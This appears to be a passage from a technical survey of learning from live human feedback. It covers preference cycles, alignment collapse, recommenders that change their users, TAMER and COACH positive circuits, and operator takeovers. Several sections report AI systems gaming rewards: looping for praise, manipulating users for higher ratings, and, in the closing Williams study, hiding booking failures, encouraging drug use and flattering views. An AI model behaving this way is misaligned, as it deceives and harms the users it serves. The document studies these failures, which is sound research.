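The policy can go round in circles. Take three styles that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, each winning with probability $\tfrac12+a$. Once the policy favours one style, most comparisons are against it, so the style that beats it gains, and so on. An even mixture of the three is a fixed point, but policies that start near it move away and keep oscillating if

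$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\eta^2}>1.$$

With win rates of 70% and only on-policy data, this happens when $\eta$ is below 0.13 for $\alpha=0.5$, and below 0.26 for $\alpha=0.9$. If the reference follows the policy completely, it happens at any $\eta$. Users would see the assistant's style keep changing even though their own tastes had stayed the same.

When preferences have a clear order, the policy can instead lose its variety. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, 55% of people prefer A, and the original reference gives both equal probability. A's win rate is 5 percentage points higher than B's whatever the mixture. With $\eta=0.1$, one round of training raises A's probability to 62%. Further rounds leave it at 62% if the reference never changes, but eventually raise it to 73% with $\alpha=0.5$ and to 99.3% with $\alpha=0.9$. If each checkpoint becomes the next reference,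 A's odds grow by 65% per round without limit, and B's probability approaches zero even though 45% of people prefer it. Chen and colleagues prove this kind of collapse for any number of responses, provided that preferences get no weaker as responses get further apart in the order.

They also give a condition that rules out cycling and guarantees convergence to one policy from any start:

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\eta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|<1.$$

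$P$ is the table of win rates, and the double bars measure how far it is from even odds. For the 70% cycle with $\alpha=0.5$ and on-policy data, the condition requires $\eta$ above 0.35, so it is cautious. A developer can satisfy it by strengthening the KL penalty, mixing in older responses, or keeping an old reference. Keeping an old reference goes against the natural habit in live training, which is to start each update from the newest checkpoint and penalise only the distance from there.

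To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built tables of win rates from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings with four responses to each prompt. They got 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a strong order, and calculated 3,000 rounds for each. The oscillations and the loss of variety both grew with $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\eta$, as predicted. However, they didn't train a language model, and they made each comparison on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity, which can itself create cycles. The results confirm how the equations behave with plausible numbers, but they don't show how often real users' preferences form cycles.

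### A reward model that follows the policy

In iterated RLHF, the policy is optimised against a reward model that will soon learn from the policy's own responses. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy, with weights $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, is the follower, and retraining gives it the weights $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit people's judgements of the leader's responses. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, then what it will score after the reward model has responded is

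$$F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)).$$

The policy's weights enter this formula twice, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}.$$

The policy gradient is the direction of change in the policy that raises its score under the current reward model. The parameter-steering term accounts for the policy's indirect effect on the score, since changing the policy changes the training data and therefore the reward model. PPO and similar algorithms compute only the policy gradient.

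Gauthier and colleagues show that including both terms amounts to ordinary training with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,a)=r(x,a)+\big\langle\bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,a)\big\rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal I(x,a)$ is the shift in the reward model's weights if response $a$ counts slightly more in its training, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which shifting those weights most raises the policy's average score. Their product therefore measures how much the policy's average score across all its responses changes when the reward model learns from $a$.

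Such foresight can help when, for example, the reward model fits people's ratings by squared error and can move all its scores up or down by a constant. After retraining, its average score on the policy's responses equals people's average rating of them. A policy that maximises its score after retraining therefore maximises that average rating, and gains nothing from responses that only the current reward model overrates. The equality doesn't hold for every reward model. For instance, one trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point, so the extra term can favour responses that cause the retrained reward model to give scores that are too high.

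Without the steering term, training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model currently overrates. Retraining on people's judgments of those responses lowers their scores, but by then the policy is moving towards another kind of response that the reward model has rarely seen and also overrates. The policy therefore keeps earning high scores for poor responses despite retraining, which Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*.

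Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts an approximate steering term back. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the reward model, so they replace it with the effect of a single gradient step. For ratings, the policy then maximises

$$r(x,a)-c\,\big(r(x,a)-U(x,a)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,a)\big\|^2,$$

where $U$ is people's true rating, $c$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how easily training changes this response's score. Suppose that $c$ times that factor is 0.5. A response that the reward model scores at 8 and people at 5 now counts as 6.5, and loses to one that both score at 7.

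A developer who knew $U$ would not need a reward model, so a second version estimates the reward model's error from how scores changed in the last retraining. If a response's score fell, the reward model had probably overrated it and may still overrate it, so this version penalizes the policy for producing it.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in simulations where they knew the true ratings. With a small neural network as the reward model, FPO reached the best policy, whereas standard training approached it and then drifted away. Widening the network's layers from 32 units to 256 also largely eliminated this collapse, as did keeping every past judgement in the training data instead of only the latest 50. Anthropic had likewise kept its old comparisons during its weekly retraining. The collapse may therefore be a danger mainly for systems that discard old feedback or use a small reward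 model to save money.

The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, as the policy. For each of 500 prompts it wrote eight responses, and training reinforced the one with the highest reward, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for people. Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

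| Version of FPO | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| With errors estimated from the last retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The version in the top row had an unfair advantage over standard training because it could query the simulated judge while choosing responses. Only the other version could run in a real product, and its lead is small and comes from one training run. The simulated judge also rated text by its estimated probability, which is not a measure of truth. The test shows that the correction can run on a language model and perhaps helps a little. It doesn't show that alignment collapse occurs in language models as large as those companies deploy.

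The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy leads to exactly one best reward model, which changes smoothly as the policy does. This excludes ordinary neural networks, where many sets of weights fit the same judgements equally well and the result of retraining depends on where it starts and when it stops. Gauthier and colleagues checked their own small network at 81 points during training, and the assumption failed at every one. Even so, the one-step approximation pointed in nearly the same direction as the formula with the full matrix (average cosine similarity 0.96). FPO may therefore be a useful heuristic in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

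### Users whose tastes follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the model and its users change together. In each round, users see several of the model's outputs and pick one, and the developer trains the next model on their picks. A vector $w_t$ describes what users like, and it moves towards what the new model shows them:

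$$w_{t+1}=(1-b)\,w_t+b\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Here $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average of features such as topic or tone over the new model's outputs, and $b$ sets how quickly tastes adapt.

If the developer trains only on users' picks, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces, and users want, only that output. Wei and colleagues prove that any output whose features differ from those of all the others will displace them if it starts as a large enough share of what the model produces and users' tastes start close enough to it. The starting point rather than merit therefore determines which output displaces the others.

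Mixing in a fixed set of outside data can prevent this. Let $m$ be the share of each round's training data that comes from users' picks. Wei and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium, and that the system reaches it from any start, if

$$m\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\quad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau},$$

where $\tau$ measures how consistently users pick what they like best. At $\tau=1$, users' picks can make up at most 0.28% of the data. Even if users pick completely at random ($\tau=0$), the formula allows only a sixth, although random picks favour nothing and any share of outside data would do. The theorem thus shows that outside data can stabilise the system but greatly overstates how much it takes.

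The experiments used far larger shares of generated images than the theorem covers. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on the picks of simulated users with $\tau=5$. When the users initially liked aeroplanes and the training data consisted only of their picks, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the images to over 95%. When they initially liked cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real photographs in every round, all ten kinds of image stayed near their original shares in both cases. But the users' tastes moved by only 1% of the remaining distance per round, so after 20 rounds they still had about 82% of their original preference. Most of the shift in the images therefore came from selection by users with nearly constant tastes, and the changes in taste that distinguish this theory had little time to affect the results.

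The choice of outside data matters as well as its amount. In another run, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each remain at least 8% of the images. When half of the training data was outside data with equal numbers of all ten kinds of image, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When the outside data was chosen to meet the target, all four stayed above 8%, even though it made up only a third of the training data. Live products contain versions of this loop. Tencent's Echo, for example, learns from finished code that its own model helped to write.

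### Why changing users can pay

In the loops so far, users change as a side effect. A learner that collects rewards over time might also be trained, in effect, to change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better, or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in terms of rewards that depend on a person's state of mind. Between them, the two papers supply the following argument:

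1. People's ratings depend on their beliefs, tastes and moods, and these change. Hardly anyone would dispute this.
2. The system's behaviour affects how they change. How much it does so has to be measured product by product, and it is probably far less for a spelling checker than for a companion that someone talks to every day.
3. In some states of mind, people give higher ratings to things the system can easily supply. This need not hold, since people may also become more demanding.
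4. Training credits an action with the rewards that follow it, including ratings from the person whom the action has changed. This depends on the algorithm, and a developer can choose otherwise.
5. Training actually finds the behaviour that changes people. Krueger and colleagues stress that an incentive can exist without a learner ever discovering it. Researchers have since trained policies that did learn to manipulate simulated users.

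If all five hold, training produces a system that changes its users because doing so raises its score. Nobody has to intend it.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives every later one +100. Leaving him alone earns 0. Over $H$ steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns

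$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2),$$

so it is the best policy whenever $H$ is greater than 2. They prove a general version for a person with two possible states of mind who can't return to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than before it, then every optimal policy makes the change, provided the horizon is long enough. Any one-off cost is eventually small compared with a gain that never stops.

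Carroll and colleagues argue that the later Bob's happiness shows the recommender served him well only if ratings from his two different states of mind can be added up as if both used the same scale. The mathematics doesn't settle whether it did, because the same numbers could also describe a teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves the rest.

They compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and found that each can either reward unwanted influence or forbid nearly everything. Five of them show the pattern:

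| Whose judgement counts | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| The person at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| The person at the start | Leaves Bob alone, but would keep an existing conspiracy theorist from changing his mind |
| The person now, ignoring all later rewards | Leaves Bob alone, but can still choose clickbait |
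| Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must prefer the result to having no AI | Leaves Bob alone, and in many cases can do nothing at all |

Live feedback normally reflects a person's preferences at the moment they give it, as when a recommender counts every click. Training on a reward model fitted before deployment is closer to using the preferences the person had at the start. Regularly retraining that reward model doesn't necessarily free someone whom the system has locked into a view, because that person will tell the developer they want more of the same.

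### Would a shorter horizon remove the incentive?

A natural remedy is to reward each response only for the immediate reaction to it. Most training of chatbots on single responses already works roughly this way. With a horizon of one step, the model loses 100 in reward by converting Bob and gains none later, so it has no incentive to convert him. A short horizon also rules out any manipulation that takes several steps, since training never credits the early steps with the later reward.

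A short horizon doesn't remove influence that is rewarded immediately. A rater judges a response after reading it, so a response that misleads or flatters the rater gets its score from someone it has already influenced. Such flattery led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. A short horizon can even make the problem worse, because it leaves out later harm. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a sensational headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the next recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses the headline, while one that plans further ahead doesn't. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

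A learner can also have a longer horizon than its designers think. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. A learner trained only on the current reward should never cooperate, and a plain policy-gradient learner almost never did. They then used population-based training, in which many such learners train side by side and the worst 20% are regularly replaced with copies of the best 20%. These learners often cooperated, although each was still learning only from its current reward. Those that had cooperated scored better when they were compared, so they were more likely to be copied. Cooperating is harmless in this game, but it stands for any behaviour that sacrifices reward now to change the conditions later.

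Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to receive the bonus for that step while cooperating again, and it wrongly credits the current action.

The result from population-based training matters for products. Suppose a company trains each response on the user's immediate reaction, but decides which checkpoints to keep by how many users are still active a month later. If some checkpoints happen to make people more dependent on the assistant, the company will tend to keep those and train the next versions from them, even though the training itself optimizes only for immediate reactions.

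Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it made. This nearly always restored the intended behaviour in their simple tests. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. That simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see, so it can't show how strong the effect is in reality.

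Users can also change when the horizon is truly short. In the agreement example, each round of training optimizes only for what current users want and gives no reward for changing them, yet their preferred level of agreement still moves from 1 to 2. A developer could detect such a change by having regular users and a comparison group judge the same responses. The comparison group could be a random set of people kept on an old version, or people who have never used the assistant.

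## Experiments with people teaching in real time

The theory above describes people with formulas. Researchers have also run experiments in which real people watch an agent and give it feedback as it learns. Most of these agents are simple, such as a Tetris player or a small wheeled robot, so one person can change an agent's behaviour within minutes. The experiments therefore show how people teach as well as what agents learn from them.

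### TAMER: teaching with two keys

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) asked people to train an agent by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. Their method, TAMER, trains a model to predict how much praise each action would earn. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction and ignores praise that might come later. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because a person who praises an action has already considered where it leads. When nobody presses a key, the model doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied.

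People press a key slightly after the action they mean. TAMER assumes that each press refers to a single recent action and shares out the credit by probability. If $g$ is the probability density of people's reaction delays, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i}g(x)\,dx.$$

One of the two test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone treated all feedback delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the latest action began 0.15 seconds before a press, it gets no credit for it. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

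Let $\phi_i$ be a list of numbers describing the situation and the action at step $i$, and let $w$ be the model's weights, so that $w\cdot\phi_i$ is the predicted praise. After feedback $h$, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(h-w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi,\qquad\bar\phi=\sum_i c_i\phi_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The prediction moves towards the feedback that the person gave.

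Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents, and told them to expect about ten minutes of practice and a real session of about fifteen. By the third game the agents cleared 66 lines per game on average. An earlier algorithm that learned from the game's own score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. The best automatic method eventually cleared over 586,000 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

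In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned automatic learner for the first five attempts and performed about equally after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. The results of both tasks suggest that people mainly help agents learn faster at the start. A few minutes of feedback replaced hundreds of practice games, but the agent then stopped improving because its teacher had no further feedback to give.

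### Positive circuits

TAMER agents choose each action only for the human feedback they expect next. Most reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. TAMER in effect sets $\gamma$ to 0. A higher value would let the agent plan, but it can fail badly with human feedback because people praise more than they criticise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game praised more than they criticised.

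Suppose an agent stands one step from its goal. Its trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal, +5 for reaching it, and −1 for only half of the steps away from it, so a step away costs 0.5 on average. Reaching the goal earns 5 and ends the task. The agent could instead step away and come back forever, which is worth

$$-0.5+\gamma-0.5\gamma^2+\gamma^3-\dots=\frac{\gamma-0.5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| Discount factor | Finish | Go back and forth |
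|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 5 | Unlimited |

When $\gamma$ is above about 0.954, the best policy never finishes the task and instead keeps stepping away and coming back for more praise. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. A bigger prize for finishing only raises the threshold, and at $\gamma=1$ no prize is big enough to break the loop. Heavy discounting avoids the loop because the praise for coming back is then worth too little to make up for the step away and the delayed prize.

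The test of this idea used the models of praise that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. A standard algorithm maximised each model's predicted praise under different discount factors. At $\gamma=1$, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, even though each collected more predicted praise than at $\gamma=0$. At $\gamma=0.99$, 18 agents ended with the worst score. The agents at $\gamma=1$ started well and then got worse, so a developer who stopped testing early would have missed the problem.

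Those people had taught an agent that considered only the next press, and they might have taught a planning agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, train a simulated robot in a maze, with each group's discount factor fixed beforehand. Success fell steadily as the factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting models contained a positive circuit. Some people tried to adapt, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. With seven to ten people per group, the difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 is convincing ($p=0.0006$), but the experiment can't distinguish 0 from 0.7.

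With $\gamma$ set to 0, however, the agent learns what to do in each situation but not what the task is for, so it can't work out a detour if something blocks its usual path. Knox and Stone later found another remedy, described in *Reinforcement learning when a human is the one providing the rewards*. They let the agent carry on after reaching the goal instead of ending the task there. In the example, an agent that restarts three steps from the goal earns 7 every three steps, or about 2.3 per step, compared with an average of 0.25 per step for going back and forth. This change reduced the problem in simple tasks and eliminated it in some of them.

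A chat assistant trained to maximize the total approval it receives over a conversation could have the same incentive, because solving the user's problem ends the conversation and the assistant then gets no more thumbs-up ratings.

### COACH: feedback depends on what came before

TAMER treats a person's feedback as a fixed property of the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. After every step, people moved a slider that ran from praise and treats (+50) to scolding and a mild electric shock (−50).

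The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw a mediocre one that took a detour, and some saw a good one that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. This was an improvement only for people who had seen the bad dog, and they praised the first step of the detour, giving it +9.8 on average. Those who had seen the mediocre dog criticised the same step, giving it −18.3, as did those who had seen the good dog, who gave it −10.8.

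MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage in a policy gradient. For action $a$ in situation $s$, that is

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the long-run reward after taking that action and $V^\pi$ is the average long-run reward from that situation under the current policy. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10. If the dog nearly always walks through the green, the detour has an advantage of 6. If it nearly always takes the shortest path, the same detour has an advantage of −4.

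The advantage doesn't match people's feedback perfectly. It is 0 for a dog that has always taken the detour, but people training that dog gave clearly negative feedback. They may have been criticising the dog for failing to improve. The experimenters had also told everyone beforehand whether their dog was bad, "alright" or good, which may have increased the differences in feedback. There is strong evidence that feedback depends on the current policy, but weaker evidence that people compute anything like an advantage.

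If feedback is an advantage, an algorithm can put it straight into the policy gradient and doesn't need a critic or a reward model. This is how COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, works. At each step it updates a record $e$ of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*, and then the policy's weights $\theta$:

$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}),\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e.$$

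Here $f$ is the person's feedback, $d$ is the delay allowed for their reaction time, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly an action's share of the feedback shrinks as the action gets older. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, with $d$ set to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve.

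The long trace lets a trainer reward a whole sequence of actions. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The robot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several steps.

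TAMER failed partly because its model is trained to predict the size of the feedback. If a trainer has pressed the praise key many times for standing still and then presses it only once, the prediction for standing still falls. It can drop below the prediction for driving forward, so the robot drives off after being praised for staying. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. However, the comparison probably favors COACH, because one of its inventors did all the training and used the teaching strategies it was built for.

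Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on a worse policy because it leaves out the discount factor. Their version multiplies feedback at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They proved that it converges if trainers are consistent, though possibly only to a local optimum. The proofs cover three kinds of feedback: rating the immediate result, saying only whether the action was right, and giving the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action.

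The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that correct behaviour earns 1 on every step forever. If feedback stops at the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping away and back forever earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.62, looping earns more than finishing, so the positive circuit returns.

### Comparisons during training

Someone has to watch a TAMER or COACH agent while it learns, which is impractical if the agent needs thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model alongside the policy. While the policy practised, contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the reward model learned from their choices. It predicted each choice by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the summed predicted rewards of the two clips,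 assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Contractors saw less than 1% of the agent's experience.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as automatic ones based on that score, except on one task where people did better. The instructions for that task told them to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. For seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

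With the same method, a simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

They then tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Performance was poor, and the agents sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. An agent new to Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing than about winning. Later comparisons would have included the endless rallies.

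This test is an early, clear demonstration of the coverage problem, but its labels came from the game's true score, not from people. The agents also started with random play and had no KL penalty to keep them near a sensible starting policy. A language model starts out writing fluent text and usually has such a penalty, so a frozen reward model is less likely to fail this badly.

### When an operator takes over a robot

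When a robot arm is about to break something, the operator has to take control, move the arm to safety and hand back control, rather than compare clips. Robots usually learn from these corrections by imitating the operator's actions. HG-DAgger, a standard example, adds each correction to the training data and trains the policy to act the same way in similar situations. The robot then learns how to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of flawless work rarely show. But it also copies the operator's clumsy movements, which are common when people steer a robot remotely.

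Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, point out that it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has given a poor lesson in driving, but a clear sign that something went wrong earlier. RLIF therefore uses the takeover itself as the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the operator takes over at step }t+1,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

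An off-policy algorithm then learns from everything that happened, including the operator's movements. Because the algorithm adds up discounted future rewards, the penalty also lowers the estimated value of the earlier actions that led to the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action ten steps before the penalised one receives about 60% of the penalty.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used artificial operators of varying skill. The operators in this table were the least skilled, and a score of 100 matches a good reference policy:

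| Task | Operator's own score | Imitation (HG-DAgger) | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

With well-timed takeovers, the policies far surpassed the operators who had trained them. But these operators were unusual because they chose poor actions yet had a separate and often much better sense of when the robot was going wrong. RLIF did worse as that sense became less accurate, and timing the takeovers at random removed most of the benefit in two of the three tasks.

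Luo and colleagues then had people supervise a real robot arm with a 3D mouse. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of clearance, and succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. Nobody had to write a reward function, which would have been very hard for the cloth. These results are impressive for so little supervision, but they come from only two tasks, and the peg task had an expert operator.

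RLIF's reward also depends on the operator's attention. An action that should have led to a takeover gets 0, the best possible score, if the operator is looking elsewhere. The reward is therefore the same whether the operator is satisfied with an action or too tired to intervene. TAMER avoids this mistake by not learning when it receives no feedback, but it then also learns nothing from the long stretches in which the agent does well.

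Later systems also use the corrections themselves. HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and live corrections together and trains an off-policy algorithm on both. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the operator's actions to shape the critic's estimates for similar actions, and compares this method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, from precise assembly to handling soft objects. Each task began with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then corrected the arm during training. The comparison includes the number of human interventions as well as successes, which matters because a robot that needs constant correction doesn't reduce the operator's work.

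Researchers now apply the same approach to large models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several examples. ConRFT combines imitation with reinforcement learning so the robot needs less practice, and HAPO uses interventions to steer the model away from unwanted movements. Another system alerts the operator when its policy is uncertain, so the operator doesn't have to watch all the time. *Semantics-to-Contact* argues that these methods make the robot learn a whole task at once and don't address changes in the camera images. A policy corrected in one workshop may therefore need more corrections in another.

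### Who the teachers were

The people in these studies gave far more feedback than ordinary users do. In the maze experiment, Knox and Stone removed three participants for giving too little. Two had given none, and the third had responded to about one step in a hundred. Each remaining participant had responded to more than one step in ten.

Even willing teachers differ and get tired. In Mountain Car, the agents trained by the five best trainers beat every automatic learner, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the best automatic learner. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one contractor's irregular schedule made a simulated robot's progress uneven. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for two of the eight robot tasks and for the backflips. Kharyal and colleagues had people rate the behaviour of simulated robots and found large differences between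 participants, even though the participants reported a low mental workload.

Trainers also tend to give less feedback as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues note that fatigue could explain this, but so could their own theory, since an action that has become routine no longer deserves special praise. The difference matters for a live product, where a drop in feedback could mean either that users are used to good work or that they have tired of reporting problems. Sessions of a few minutes or hours are too short to tell which effect would dominate over months of use.

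### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people notice when a system gets worse after they correct it. They recruited 308 people online and kept the 280 who gave relevant feedback and passed an attention check. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and marked where they would have acted differently. The system then proposed a new policy. This happened five times, and in most groups participants could accept or reject each update after seeing the old and new policies side by side.

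In a group that got every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the grid where the person had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average over 18 grids. A correction can improve the policy in the situation the user is correcting while making it worse in others.

How often participants chose the better policy depended heavily on which demonstration they saw. All of them had been warned that updates could make the agent worse. Some saw the two policies on the grid they had just corrected. When an update had made the agent worse overall, they chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Others saw a grid on which the two policies' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet people who saw the grid they had corrected felt more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see what their feedback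 had changed.

The system picked whichever of six ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. The agent did not learn from them, so the study tests people's judgement of updates rather than a training method. The system also used the task's true scoring rule to choose the revealing grid. A company that updates a chatbot from live feedback has no such rule, so it would need another way to find conversations where a new version does worse.

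## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can have a language model play the user. Because they write the user's situation themselves, they know what would have helped and can give each response a true score, which a live product lacks. They can also study how a policy learns harmful behaviour, such as talking users into taking drugs, without hurting anyone. It would be unethical to run such an experiment on real people.

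The drawback of simulated users is that the researchers decide how those users react. If a simulated user rewards lies, the experiment shows how training on that user's feedback changes the model, but not how many real users reward lies.

### Training on simulated thumbs

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps until user satisfaction stopped rising:

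1. The current model talks to simulated users for one or two turns.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rates the model's messages.
3. Conversations with especially good ratings count as thumbs up, and those with especially bad ones as thumbs down.
4. KTO trains the model on both kinds, and the new model starts the next round.

The user was usually a second copy of Llama-3-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

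| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hearing that the booking worked | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
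| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

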